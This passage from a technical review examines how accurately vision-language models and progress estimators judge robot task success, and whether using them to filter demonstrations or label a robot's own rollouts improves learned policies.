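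The average error also hides large differences between robots and scenes. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.10 grades on one pick-and-place dataset and by 1.39 on a dataset from a two-armed robot. The average doesn't show whether grades are too high or too low, either. In the earlier closed-drawer example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a failure. Lee and colleagues also found that it gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer. Both mistakes raise the average error, but only the first would put a failure into a filtered dataset.

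### Pass or fail across 14 sources

FailBench tests the simpler task of judging whether an attempt succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and about three quarters of the failures happened naturally. They measured the balanced accuracy of 13 models, where guessing scores 0.50. The best was Gemini 3 Flash with 0.77, followed by the open model Gemma-4-31B with 0.75. No model exceeded 0.60 on close-fitting assembly.

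A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 might, for example, accept 77% of successes and 23% of failures. If a policy succeeds in 40% of its rollouts, about 31% of the rollouts this detector accepts would be failures.

RoboReward scored 0.62 on FailBench, below the 0.68 of the Qwen model it started from. This is hard to reconcile with its first place on RoboRewardBench. The conflict remains on the 100 FailBench clips that come from RoboRewardBench. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.86 on those clips and RoboReward scored 0.71, even though Gemini had the larger average error when Lee and colleagues compared grades on the full RoboRewardBench.

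The results probably differ because the tests measure different things. A model that gives a perfect attempt a 4 is only one grade off, but a pass-or-fail test with a cut-off at 5 counts this as an error. Similarly, RoboReward can rank attempts well, as it did on RRM-Bench-1K, even when a fixed cut-off works badly on a new robot. On FailBench, it made both kinds of error. It classified all 30 failures in a set of staged kitchen tasks as successes, but elsewhere its errors overlapped strongly with those of two detectors that labelled almost everything a failure, which suggests that it also rejected many successes.

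The other four detectors fine-tuned to find robot failures also scored below their starting models, though two of them by less than half a percentage point. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning made the models worse outside their training data. That seems right for RoboReward and at least two of the others, but the comparison covers only five models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters.

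FailBench also shows how an unbalanced test can make a detector look more accurate than it is. The detector RoboFAC-7B has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a detector that classified every attempt as a failure would have scored about the same. On a balanced set of 60 attempts from the same source, RoboFAC-7B classified all 30 failures correctly but also classified 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

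The team informally read through some of the errors and found that models mostly noticed when a robot handled the wrong object, but more often missed objects released in the wrong place and grippers that had closed on nothing. This fits the results on wrong destinations in RRM-Bench-1K.

### Agreement with human rankings

Tian and colleagues tested whether progress estimators rank rollouts as people do, because a yes-or-no label can't distinguish a careful success from one that nearly broke something. They used 723 tasks from RoboArena, each with two to six rollouts that a person had scored from 0 to 100. For every pair with different human scores, they checked whether the model ranked the same rollout higher. Choosing at random would give an accuracy of 0.50.

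On pick-and-place tasks, ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL (with GPT-5 as its VLM) matched the human order in 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to subtler standards of quality and safety, and they give two examples. In the first, recorded on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models continued to give high scores. In the second, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them from a cup onto a plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Both robots got most of the way to the goal, so a model that mainly measures progress is unlikely to give them low scores.

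The team added up each model's scores over all the frames of a rollout, which may also have lowered agreement. If the scores are progress levels, a robot that stays at 60% for 100 frames gets a total of 60, while a robot that rises steadily from 0 to 100% in 50 frames gets about 25, even though it finished the task. Using the final score, or sampling the same number of frames from every video, would avoid this. The comparison also counts a pair of rollouts with human scores of 50 and 51 as much as a pair with scores of 0 and 100, although people might easily reverse the first pair on another day.

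### What an agreement rate leaves out

All these tests treat the human label as correct. For RoboRewardBench, one person checked each video and could see the proposed grade and a written justification from GPT-5 mini, which makes a doubtful grade easier to accept. The team also discarded examples that the annotator rejected, and Navasardyan and colleagues replaced ambiguous clips they found while checking about a quarter of FailBench. Both decisions make the labels more reliable but remove some of the attempts that would be hardest for a detector to judge in practice.

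A model's rate of agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which people agree with each other. Human raters in the household tests by Du and colleagues agreed only about 88% of the time. If two people ranked tool-use rollouts in the same order 70% of the time, a model's 62% would look much better than it does against a perfect score.

Small samples are another problem. Only 47 of Tian and colleagues' tasks involved tool use. With one pair of rollouts per task, the 95% confidence interval around 62% would run from about 48% to 76%, which includes chance. Many tasks had more pairs, but pairs from the same task aren't independent, so the interval may not be much narrower. Flora-Rewarder's one error in 34 failures is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

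The same model can also give different answers to the same videos. In tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 of the 30 staged kitchen failures in one run with its recommended settings and 17 in another with settings meant to reduce randomness.

Finally, a measured accuracy applies only to the kind of execution tested. Liang and colleagues deliberately collected rare errors, which would probably be less common in ordinary use. FailBench covers only robot arms with simple two-fingered grippers, mostly working at a table. The policies in these benchmarks also hadn't been trained against the detectors.

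For filtering demonstrations, the most relevant results are those on recordings of robots operated by people. FailBench has a natural set of these from RH20T, a large collection in which operators rated their own attempts. About 7% of the rated recordings were failures, but the benchmark uses equal numbers of successes and failures. Gemma had the highest balanced accuracy at 0.71, compared with 0.63 for RoboReward and 0.60 for Gemini 3 Flash. If Gemma misjudged successes and failures at the same rate, using it to filter the original collection would reduce the share of failures from about 7% to 3%, but would also discard 29% of the good demonstrations.

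## Does filtering demonstrations with them produce better policies?

Operators usually complete the task they demonstrate, so a success detector finds few failures to remove. But a successful demonstration can still be bad for training. An operator may stop to think, fumble a grasp or smooth the same sleeve three times, and behaviour cloning teaches the policy to do the same. Some operators also use techniques that work for a person but not for a policy that imitates them with small errors. A few failures are also mislabelled as successes.

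A filter can drop whole recordings, cut out segments or change how much each moment counts in training. Suppose an operator takes 60 seconds to fold a shirt and spends ten of them fumbling with a sleeve. Dropping the recording loses 50 seconds of good folding. Cutting out only the fumble keeps those 50 seconds, including the recovery if the cut ends before it starts. Weighting keeps the whole recording but gives the fumble less weight. Success detectors mainly help with dropping whole recordings, while cutting and weighting need a progress estimator's score for each moment.

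### From predicted progress to a training weight

Chen and colleagues used SARM, their stage-based progress estimator, to weight demonstrations in a method they call reward-aligned behaviour cloning. Their policy predicts 25 actions at a time, which is a little under a second of movement. For each such piece of a demonstration, the method first calculates how much SARM's predicted progress φ rises:

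r = φ(oₜ₊₂₅) − φ(oₜ)

During training, the software keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these gains, and sets μ to zero if it is negative. It then turns each gain into a provisional weight, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

w̃ = (r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ

An average gain therefore gets a weight of 0.5. Two rules override this formula. Any gain above 0.01 gets the full weight of 1, and any loss of progress gets 0. A robot that gained 0.01 with every piece would finish in about 83 seconds, a pace that only the fastest 5% of the demonstrations reached. The training loss is the weighted average of the usual imitation losses ℓ:

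L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The table shows four pieces of a demonstration with invented gains, assuming that μ and σ are both 0.005.

| What happens | Gain in progress | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A folded sleeve comes undone | −0.003 | 0 |
| The operator pauses | 0 | 0.25 |
| The operator slowly smooths the shirt | 0.004 | 0.45 |
| The operator makes a quick, clean fold | 0.012 | 1 |

The pause still gets a quarter of the full weight. The formula gives a complete standstill no weight only if the mean gain is at least twice the standard deviation. So the method removes backward steps entirely but may only reduce the influence of hesitation.

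To test it, the team fine-tuned π0, a general robot policy with public weights, on 200 hours of T-shirt folding. Each policy had 12 attempts from a flat shirt and 12 from a crumpled one:

| Training data | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only recordings under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 | 0 |
| All 200 hours, weights from ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All 200 hours, weights from SARM | 10 | 8 |

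SARM's weights clearly produced a better policy than training on everything. The policy trained with ReWiND's weights did no better on flat shirts than one trained on recordings selected by duration, so the quality of the progress estimator seems to matter. But the gap between 8 and 3 successes on crumpled shirts could be due to chance, because there were so few attempts. SARM also needed people to mark the stages in several hundred recordings, while ReWiND did not.

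### Cutting out slow progress

*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) does not use stage labels. It learns to predict how fast a task is advancing from fast demonstrations replayed at varying speeds and sometimes backwards. A score of 1 matches the average pace of those demonstrations, 0 means no progress, and a negative score means the task is going backwards. The filter keeps a one-second piece of a demonstration only if the score at its end is above 1. In the T-shirt tests, the method also weighted each remaining piece by its score.

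The team, which shares several members with the SARM team, trained policies on three sets of successful T-shirt demonstrations. Each larger set allowed longer recordings, which tend to contain more hesitation and retries. The team gave each policy 20 attempts.

| Longest recording allowed | Successes, all data | Successes, filtered | Folds per hour, all data | Folds per hour, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
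| 60 seconds | 20 | 20 | 31.6 | 56.3 |
| 90 seconds | 2 | 19 | 1.5 | 27.4 |
| 120 seconds | 0 | 14 | 0 | 16.3 |

Policies trained on the larger sets without filtering often got stuck making tiny adjustments to the shirt until the four-minute limit. Filtering prevented most of these failures, and the paper highlights the 18-fold increase in folds per hour on the 90-second set. But unfiltered training on the 60-second set produced 31.6 folds per hour, more than filtered training on either larger set. A limit on recording length would therefore have avoided the drop in performance without a learned model. The first row is better evidence for WARP-RM because filtering raised the rate by 78% even though those recordings were all short.

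The threshold also mattered a lot. When the team lowered it from 1 to 0 on the 90-second set, the filter removed only 3% of the data, and the policy succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts. So most of the gain came from removing slow progress rather than standstills and backward steps. On a second real task, putting bottles in a bin, the filter kept 31% of the data and raised the number of bottles placed from 59 to 74 out of 80.

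### Scoring whole recordings

GVL can filter recordings by their value-order correlation (VOC). Ma and colleagues found that VOC was mostly high for clean attempts and often low for failed or repetitive ones, so it can help separate good recordings from bad ones when the same estimator is used for all of them.

The filtering experiment used six simulated two-armed tasks. For each task, a policy that succeeded about half the time made 1,000 attempts, and the filter kept those that GVL scored above 0.5 on VOC. About 71% of the kept attempts were successes, or 85% when the prompt included a worked example. Policies trained on the filtered data did better than policies trained on all the attempts, at every threshold tested. The data were policy rollouts with many failures, so the gain is probably weak evidence about filtering human demonstrations, most of which succeed.

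On real demonstrations, the team used GVL to weight individual steps, as Ma, Sodhani and colleagues had done with VIP's distances. Across seven tasks with ten attempts each, weighting helped on four, made no difference on one and hurt on two. Total successes rose only from 37.5 to about 40 out of 70, counting partial credit. On the two tasks where weighting hurt, opening a drawer and removing gears, the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly, and the average VOC was below 0.2, compared with above 0.4 on every other task. Practitioners could therefore check VOC on a few good demonstrations before trusting the weights, though seven tasks are too few to set a cut-off.

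Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on the related problem of finding relevant segments in a large collection of unlabelled recordings, which showed a two-armed robot doing many different things. Robometer picked the 100 segments that best matched an instruction, and the team fine-tuned a policy on them. On two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a red drawer, these policies succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on segments from the best competing method.

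Some competing methods also found mostly relevant segments, but more of their segments showed failed or clumsy attempts. A segment can therefore show the right task and still be poor training data. The experiment compares ways of choosing 100 segments, so it doesn't measure how much a lab would gain by filtering demonstrations it had collected for one task.

### Successful for a person, useful for a robot

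All the filters so far evaluate what happened in the recording. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) assume that every demonstration succeeded and estimate whether the robot can reproduce it. In one of their examples, a person successfully picks up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon tends to slip when a policy copies the grasp slightly wrong. Nothing in the recording would lead a success detector or a progress estimator to reject this demonstration.

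Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run several of its checkpoints and record which rollouts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from the robot's state at each moment whether the rollout succeeded.
4. Apply the classifier to every moment of each demonstration, and drop the demonstration if its average score is below the average score of the rollouts used for training.

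The team then trains a new policy on the remaining demonstrations. The classifier can overfit to the behavior of one checkpoint, so they train several classifiers on rollouts from different checkpoints and keep the one that best predicts the outcomes for the last checkpoint. Without this step, average success on a simulated peg task fell from 94% to 89%.

Training on all the demonstrations gave 80% on that task. On a harder simulated insertion task, Demo-SCORE raised success from 58% to 91%. The demonstrations for these tests deliberately mixed different strategies, several of them scripted. In two of the mixtures, Demo-SCORE removed exactly as many demonstrations as the script had supplied. This suggests that it mainly separated the two sources, but real datasets rarely divide so clearly.

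The real-robot tests are more convincing because people gave all the demonstrations. Filtering raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks, with 30 attempts per policy. Demo-SCORE tended to remove demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or held a marker by the edge of its cap. On a fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the original policy never succeeded, while the policy trained on the filtered demonstrations succeeded in 20% of attempts.

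Demo-SCORE uses about 100 labelled rollouts per task, though in simulation it worked almost as well with fewer. It also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds, or at least completes some of the steps. Its classifier may not be essential. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a simpler score, based on how closely a demonstration resembles successful rollouts, that performed about as well as the paper's own version of Demo-SCORE.

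Another approach estimates what each demonstration contributes to training, without judging success or progress. DataMIL, for example, learns to predict how a policy's performance depends on the choice of training data. This is closer to what a lab wants to know, but Chen and colleagues say such methods require a lot of computation and are hard to tune.

DemInf is an alternative that needs no rollouts. It scores a demonstration by the mutual information between the robot's states and actions, which measures how much the state reveals about the action that follows. The score is high when the actions vary but follow predictably from what the robot senses, which should make them easier to imitate, and low when an operator acts differently in the same situation for no visible reason.

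### Better selection or just less data?

Filtering changes both which data a policy learns from and how much. Training usually runs for a fixed number of steps, so the policy also sees each remaining example more often. To isolate the effect of selection, a study has to compare the filtered dataset with a random subset of the same size. The SARM and Demo-SCORE papers don't include this comparison, and neither do WARP-RM's real-robot experiments.

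*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that receives two frames recorded two seconds apart and predicts how much time would normally separate them. If it predicts half a second, the robot has a shortfall of a second and a half. SCIZOR spreads this shortfall over the moments in between and mixes in the average for the whole recording, so a clumsy operator's good moments also get somewhat higher, meaning worse, scores. It then removes moments whose score exceeds a threshold. Most of the removed segments that the team inspected showed slow movement, failed grasps or pauses.

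SCIZOR also removes near-duplicates, and the 15.4% average improvement in its abstract includes that effect. The table shows success rates for progress-based removal alone, averaged over the tasks in each dataset. Within each dataset, all the filters removed about the same amount of data.

| Dataset | All data | Random removal | Progress-based removal | DemInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic, six operators of mixed skill | 57% | 55% | 61% | 65% |
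| Sirius-Fleet, rollouts with human corrections | 48% | 45% | 63% | 59% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 20% | 21% | 25% | – |

Progress-based removal beat random removal on RoboMimic, Open X-Embodiment and Sirius-Fleet, so the selection itself helped. The gains on the first two are probably slightly overstated, because the team chose the threshold by its results on those datasets. The gain was largest on Sirius-Fleet, even though the team did not tune the threshold there and the filter removed only about 8% of the data. But the Sirius-Fleet recordings mix the robot's own actions with human corrections, so the result may not apply to ordinary demonstrations. DemInf did better than progress-based removal on RoboMimic, where whole recordings differ in quality because some operators were less skilled.

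Yu and colleagues ran a larger comparison in simulation. They tested each policy in the same 512 scenes, where the task was to put six bottles in a bin. Every filter kept 31.5% of the data from the 2,438 demonstrations.

| Data selected by | Bottles placed per scene | Scenes with all six placed |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (all data) | 3.89 | 9.4% |
| Chance | 3.77 | 10.9% |
| ReWiND | 3.78 | 9.4% |
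| SARM | 4.19 | 20.5% |
| SCIZOR | 4.30 | 19.1% |
| DemInf | 4.33 | 18.8% |
| WARP-RM | 4.53 | 25.0% |

The clearest evidence that filtering can help comes from a comparison that trained the same policy for the same number of steps on an equal amount of data from each filter. The policy trained on WARP-RM's selection placed 20% more bottles than one trained on a random selection. ReWiND's selection did no better than a random one, so not every progress estimator makes a good filter. DemInf, which doesn't estimate progress, came second. WARP-RM beat DemInf again in a second training run, but WARP-RM's developers ran the comparison, and it covers only one task.

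In the same paper's tests on real T-shirts, policies trained on data filtered with SARM or SCIZOR succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts when the data included recordings of up to 90 seconds, while those trained with DemInf reached 18 and those with WARP-RM 20. But SARM and SCIZOR had kept about two thirds of the data and the other two methods a third, so the difference may reflect how much each method removed more than how well it chose what to keep.

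SARM, SCIZOR, WARP-RM and Demo-SCORE all compare their methods with training on all the demonstrations, but none compares them with having people watch the demonstrations and pick the good ones. The closest substitute is a limit on demonstration length, which did surprisingly well on the T-shirt task. A person might recognise a fumble better than any of these models, but would find it harder to predict which grasps a robot can't copy.

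### What the removed data might have taught

In the bottle simulation, removing more than two thirds of the data at random reduced the number of bottles placed by only 3%. The demonstrations were evidently very repetitive, so filters could remove many of them with little harm. Losing data can also matter less when training is too short to use all of it. SARM's policies trained for 40,000 steps with 32 samples per step, or about 1.3 million samples, while 200 hours of recordings contain more than 21 million frames, so most frames would have gone unused even without filtering.

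Filtering can still remove too much data. GVL's strictest threshold left too little, so its policies were slightly worse than those from more lenient thresholds. In SCIZOR's tests of progress-based removal, the best amount to remove was 30% on RoboMimic but only 10% on the much more varied Open X-Embodiment.

Filtering out recoveries is a particular concern because a policy that never sees one may not know what to do after a slip. WARP-RM gave lower scores to 23 of 24 marked mistakes than to productive moments from the same recordings, but a slow, careful recovery could score just as low. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their filter keeps useful recoveries. However, on one set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues informally observed that a policy trained on data filtered with SCIZOR returned to the task and retried after a failure, while the original policy tended to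 pause or move back and forth.

If a robot often fails when the strawberry is at the far edge of the table, Demo-SCORE's classifier may learn that reaching there predicts failure. It would then remove the demonstrations that cover this position, although the robot probably needs more of them. Chen and colleagues recognise that filtering may narrow the range of situations a policy can handle, and recommend Demo-SCORE only for the final stage of training on a particular task.

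The tests were not designed to detect this kind of narrowing. Most used the same tasks and similar scenes as the demonstrations. The simulated tests for Open X-Embodiment left out changes in lighting and texture. Yu and colleagues repeated any real-world bottle trial in which the robot knocked over the bin, because no demonstration showed how to recover from that.

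## Can robots improve on rollouts that a detector has labelled?

Unlike demonstrations, rollouts often fail, especially when the policy is still weak. A detector then has to find a few successes among many failures. If it finds them reliably, the robot can practise without a person watching, and its successful attempts become new training data.

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, describe the general procedure as a loop:

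1. Train a policy on human demonstrations.
2. Run the policy many times and label each rollout as a success or a failure.
3. Add the accepted rollouts to the demonstrations.
4. Train a new policy on the combined data and go back to step 2.

Suppose a policy trained on 100 demonstrations opens the middle drawer in 20 of 100 rollouts. A perfect detector would accept those 20, so the next policy would train on 120 recordings. The new recordings show movements that the policy can carry out, which isn't true of every demonstration. But they come from situations that the policy could already handle. If it always fails when the cabinet stands at an angle, no accepted rollout will show how to open the drawer at that angle. If it never succeeds, the detector will accept no rollouts and the next policy will have no new recordings to train on.

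### Copying the successes or labelling everything

The simplest version is filtered behaviour cloning, which trains only on demonstrations and accepted rollouts. With o for the robot's observation, c for the instruction and a for the recorded action, the loss is:

L = −Σ over accepted recordings: log π(a | o, c)

The alternative is to keep every rollout and give the policy the label as an extra input, I:

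L = −Σ over all recordings: log π(a | o, c, I)

The policy learns how actions labelled "good" differ from actions labelled "bad". When the robot is in use, the software always sets the label I to "good".

RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in *π*0.6* (2025), works this way but labels individual moments. It trains a value function on the rollouts and compares the function's predictions with what happened. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, reproduced the method for a robot that moves a chess piece. In their version, the advantage of a moment is the progress the robot made over the next second minus the progress the value function predicted. Moments with an advantage above a threshold count as good. If the gripper grasps the handle well and then slips, the grasp can therefore get good labels and the slip bad ones.

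The value function still needs a separate success label, because its training targets depend on how each rollout ended. In Kripner and Straka's reproduction, the simulator determined whether the drawer opened. The original RECAP also had a person take over during rollouts to correct the policy.

Wrong labels can harm both methods. In the conditioned version, a false positive labels failed actions "good", the label the robot uses later, and a false negative labels good actions "bad".

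### How many failures get through

Suppose a detector accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The table shows what it accepts from 1,000 rollouts by policies of different quality.

| Policy's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among accepted rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 60% | 540 | 40 | 7% |

This is the precision formula from earlier with different numbers, but it is easier to follow as odds:

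successes : failures among accepted rollouts = (p / (1 − p)) × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

A detector that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures multiplies the odds of success by 9 among the rollouts it accepts. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has one success for every 19 failures, so its accepted rollouts contain nine successes for every 19 failures. A policy would already have to succeed half the time for its accepted rollouts to contain nine successes for every failure. For the 5% policy to reach that ratio, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

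So the loop gets the worst data from the policies that most need improvement. A detector with a 10% false-positive rate is also better than most of those in the accuracy tests. With the 77% true-positive rate and 23% false-positive rate assumed earlier for the best model on FailBench, the odds that a rollout is a success rise only 3.3-fold when the model accepts it. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time, more than half of the accepted rollouts are failures.

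Adding demonstrations lowers the share of failures in the data. If the 5% policy's accepted rollouts are combined with 1,000 clean demonstrations, the 95 failures make up about 8% of the total. But autonomous practice is meant to collect far more rollouts than demonstrations. If the policy collected 10,000 rollouts, failures would make up about 40% of the combined data.

Repeating the loop can help if the detector's errors are scattered. If each new policy trained only on accepted rollouts and succeeded exactly as often as they did, the success rate would rise from 5% to 32% after one round and to 81% after two, because each round would multiply the odds of success by 9. This is optimistic, because if the detector keeps accepting the same kind of failure, that failure will become more common with each round. A lab should therefore measure the detector's error rates after each round, on rollouts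 from the new policy.

### Loops that can use failures

In RoboCat, one of the best-known early examples of a robot learning from its own rollouts, Bousmalis and colleagues used hindsight relabelling rather than filtered behaviour cloning. They gave the policy an image of the finished task as its goal. Hindsight relabelling uses each rollout's last image as that goal. The rollout always reaches this image, so the goal is correct even if the intended task failed. If a robot drops a strawberry beside a bowl, the recording is still a valid example of how to put a strawberry beside a bowl.

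The team could therefore keep the failures. Across 11 real-robot tasks, fine-tuned policies produced about 112,000 rollouts, about two thirds of which counted as failures. The new training set combined all the rollouts with the earlier data. An earlier version of RoboCat, trained on fewer tasks, sampled successes and failures equally often within each task.

The success detectors were used in two other ways. They helped determine which task the robot could attempt next, so that removing a fruit from the bowl could reset the scene for putting it in. They also identified successful rollouts so that the last image of one could serve as the goal for another. In the earlier version, successful rollouts used a borrowed goal half the time and their own last image the other half. A false positive could pair a failed rollout with an image of a finished task, but it didn't determine whether the rollout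 was used for training.

To measure the benefit, the team trained two smaller models. One had 500 demonstrations for each of four new tasks, and the other also had the robot's own rollouts of those tasks. The second did better on all four. This shows that the rollouts were useful after one round of practice, but it doesn't show that the detectors' labels were the reason. When the team fine-tuned a model on only a small set of demonstrations, leaving out the failures worked best. Failures may be easier to use in a large, mixed dataset than in a small one.

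Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, ran a more automated loop on five robot arms. In their system, SOAR, a VLM is given an image of the table and picks a feasible task from a list, such as opening a closed drawer. An image-editing model then generates pictures of the intermediate steps, and the policy tries to reach the state shown in each picture in turn. The VLM judges from the last frame whether the task succeeded. The robots practised for about 120 robot-hours in ten scenes. Training on the resulting data raised average success from 28% to 57%, with no new demonstrations from those scenes.

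It isn't clear how much the detector contributed. The paper's description of the method says the team retrained the policy only on rollouts the VLM had accepted, but its results section says SOAR doesn't use the VLM's success labels and relies on hindsight relabelling instead. The team presents this as protection against false positives. If the VLM wrongly accepts a failed attempt to open a drawer, a policy trained on instructions learns the failed actions as the way to "open the drawer", while one trained on goal images learns only how to reach the scene the attempt actually produced.

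That argument is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly. On six tasks, the policy given goal images improved from 33% to 58% after training on data from the same scene, and to 65% with data from all ten scenes. A policy trained directly on instructions improved from 0% to 32% and 28%, respectively. It remained much worse, but it gained at least as much from the same-scene data as the goal-image policy did. Much of the final gap was there before this training, because the instruction-based policy couldn't handle instructions about unfamiliar objects.

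### Replacing true labels with a VLM's

Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning*, compared a VLM's labels with true ones. Their system, SILVR, plans with a video model that generates a short video of the robot doing the task. A second network then infers the actions that lead from one frame to the next. After each round of practice, they fine-tuned both models on the accepted rollouts.

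The SILVR experiments used 12 simulated MetaWorld tasks that were not in the initial demonstrations. The simulator labelled the rollouts in one version of the loop, and a VLM labelled them in another. The last row gives results for a policy that predicts actions directly and learned from its own successful rollouts.

| Learner and source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
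|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVR, simulator | 14.7% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| SILVR, VLM | 17.0% | 24.4% | 28.7% | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| Ordinary policy, simulator | 5.6% | 12.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 23.2% |

Success rose by 21 percentage points over four rounds with the VLM's labels, compared with 30 points with true labels, so the VLM's mistakes slowed the improvement but didn't stop it. This is the best evidence among these studies that a robot can keep improving over repeated rounds using labels from an off-the-shelf judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked better as the judge than GPT-5.

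The choice of learner mattered more than the source of the labels. SILVR with imperfect labels reached a much higher final success rate than the ordinary policy with true labels, partly because it started from a higher one. Even with true labels, SILVR improved little after about five rounds. Luo and colleagues suspect that it had converged on one way of doing each task and kept collecting similar rollouts.

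They also tried using every rollout without a filter. This brought very little improvement in MetaWorld, but success kept rising from round to round on a real arm that had to push a cup or open a drawer of a named colour. Only the real-robot system combined SILVR's own video model with one trained on internet videos. Luo and colleagues argue that their model still learned from failed rollouts how the objects looked and moved, and that the internet model helped turn this knowledge into good plans. When they removed the internet model, the real robot's performance improved little or got worse.

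A filter therefore seems less important when another part of the system already has information about what the finished task should look like. Every training round for the real-robot cup task also included the original demonstrations, which may have limited the damage from failures. In both real-robot tasks, people supplied the labels for the filtered version, so the result for VLM labels comes only from simulation.

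Reinforcement learning is another way to use failed rollouts. Ghasemipour and colleagues used the predicted number of steps left in a task as both the reward and the success detector while their robots practised.

### Small gains even with good labels

Mirchandani and colleagues originally wanted to test the loop on laundry, and first reduced the task to folding a single sock. A policy trained on 250 demonstrations succeeded about 30% of the time. Simple rules based on the sock's shape and area couldn't reliably tell whether it was folded. The team then trained a classifier on 200 demonstrations and 700 hand-labelled rollouts, but it misjudged 10% to 20% of validation examples. If that error rate applied equally to successes and failures, then at a 30% success rate, 21% to 37% of the rollouts it accepted would be failures. Changing the sock and the table surface didn't solve the problem.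 For example, the policy often folded the sock twice into a Z shape, which is hard to recognise without depth information.

So the team switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where checking colours in the image was enough to detect success. But a detector removes only one of the reasons why a person has to stay near the robot. The same policy became less successful over several hundred rollouts in a day, then recovered after the mitt had been left unused for a few hours, probably because handling had slightly changed the mitt's shape. The mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach about once in every 100 rollouts, until the team tied a string to it.

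For the main comparison, the team chose seven simulated and real tasks that avoided most of these difficulties. The comparison included more than 100 hours of autonomous collection and more than 10,000 real-world evaluations. Several versions of the loop improved the policy, but only by around 10%, and collecting a few more demonstrations was a better use of human effort. Success was easy to detect in the chosen tasks, so label errors probably don't explain the small gains. Autonomous collection might be more worthwhile for a lab that already has a working detector and a way to reset the scene, since much of the effort went into building these.

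In the chess study, Kripner and Straka fine-tuned π0.5, a general robot policy, to move a king between two named squares on an otherwise empty board. They first trained a policy on 1,000 simulated demonstrations, then collected 1,000 of its rollouts and trained new policies on both. A simulator judged every rollout, so the labels had no errors. The table shows success in 1,000 test trials after the same number of training updates.

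| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Demonstrations and successful rollouts | 32.9% |
| Demonstrations and all rollouts, labelled by a value function as in RECAP | 30.0% |
| Demonstrations and all rollouts, labelled by outcome | 29.8% |

Each result is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so none of the methods clearly helped. The policy trained with outcome labels did respond to them, succeeding 30% of the time with the "good" label and 24% with the "bad" one. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between labelled and unlabelled behaviour, lowered success to 23% at the strongest setting. *π*0.6* warns that strong guidance can push a robot towards extreme, aggressive actions.

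These results show that correct labels don't guarantee a measurable improvement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. The original policy succeeded in about 32% of its rollouts, so filtered behaviour cloning added only about 320 recordings to the 1,000 demonstrations. In the same study, increasing the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to about 3,200 raised success from 32% to 40% with longer training. Interpolating between those results on a logarithmic scale suggests that 320 more demonstrations would add about two percentage points. The successful rollouts also added about two points with the same longer training, so they may have been as useful as new demonstrations, but the test couldn't detect such a small effect.

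A larger round used 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 rollouts. The policy with outcome labels reached 46%, compared with 48% for the policy trained on demonstrations alone. Kripner and Straka made this comparison after 79,000 updates, when the demonstration-only policy had seen fewer than half of its demonstrations. Their scaling results showed that extra demonstrations don't help until training has gone through the existing ones. More data therefore couldn't have helped yet, although better labels could have.

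The study is also weak evidence against RECAP, which made real robots faster and more reliable at longer tasks. Kripner and Straka left out RECAP's specialised pretraining. In a separate test, they replaced its human corrections with an automatic coach that took over when the king was about to fall or the gripper missed. RECAP-style training on the coached rollouts raised success from 30% to 35% on one set of test moves but lowered it from 50% to 46% on an easier set. They trained only one policy for each setting, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs.

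### Labelling rollouts that never happened

Practice on a real robot is slow, so some researchers let the policy practise in a world model, a learned simulator that generates video predicting the results of the robot's actions. A detector then has to judge generated video, which creates a new kind of false positive. The video may show an open drawer even though the same actions might have missed the handle on a real robot. Wan and colleagues note that this makes a policy look better than it is. The detector can't find this error from the video alone, because the video does show a success.

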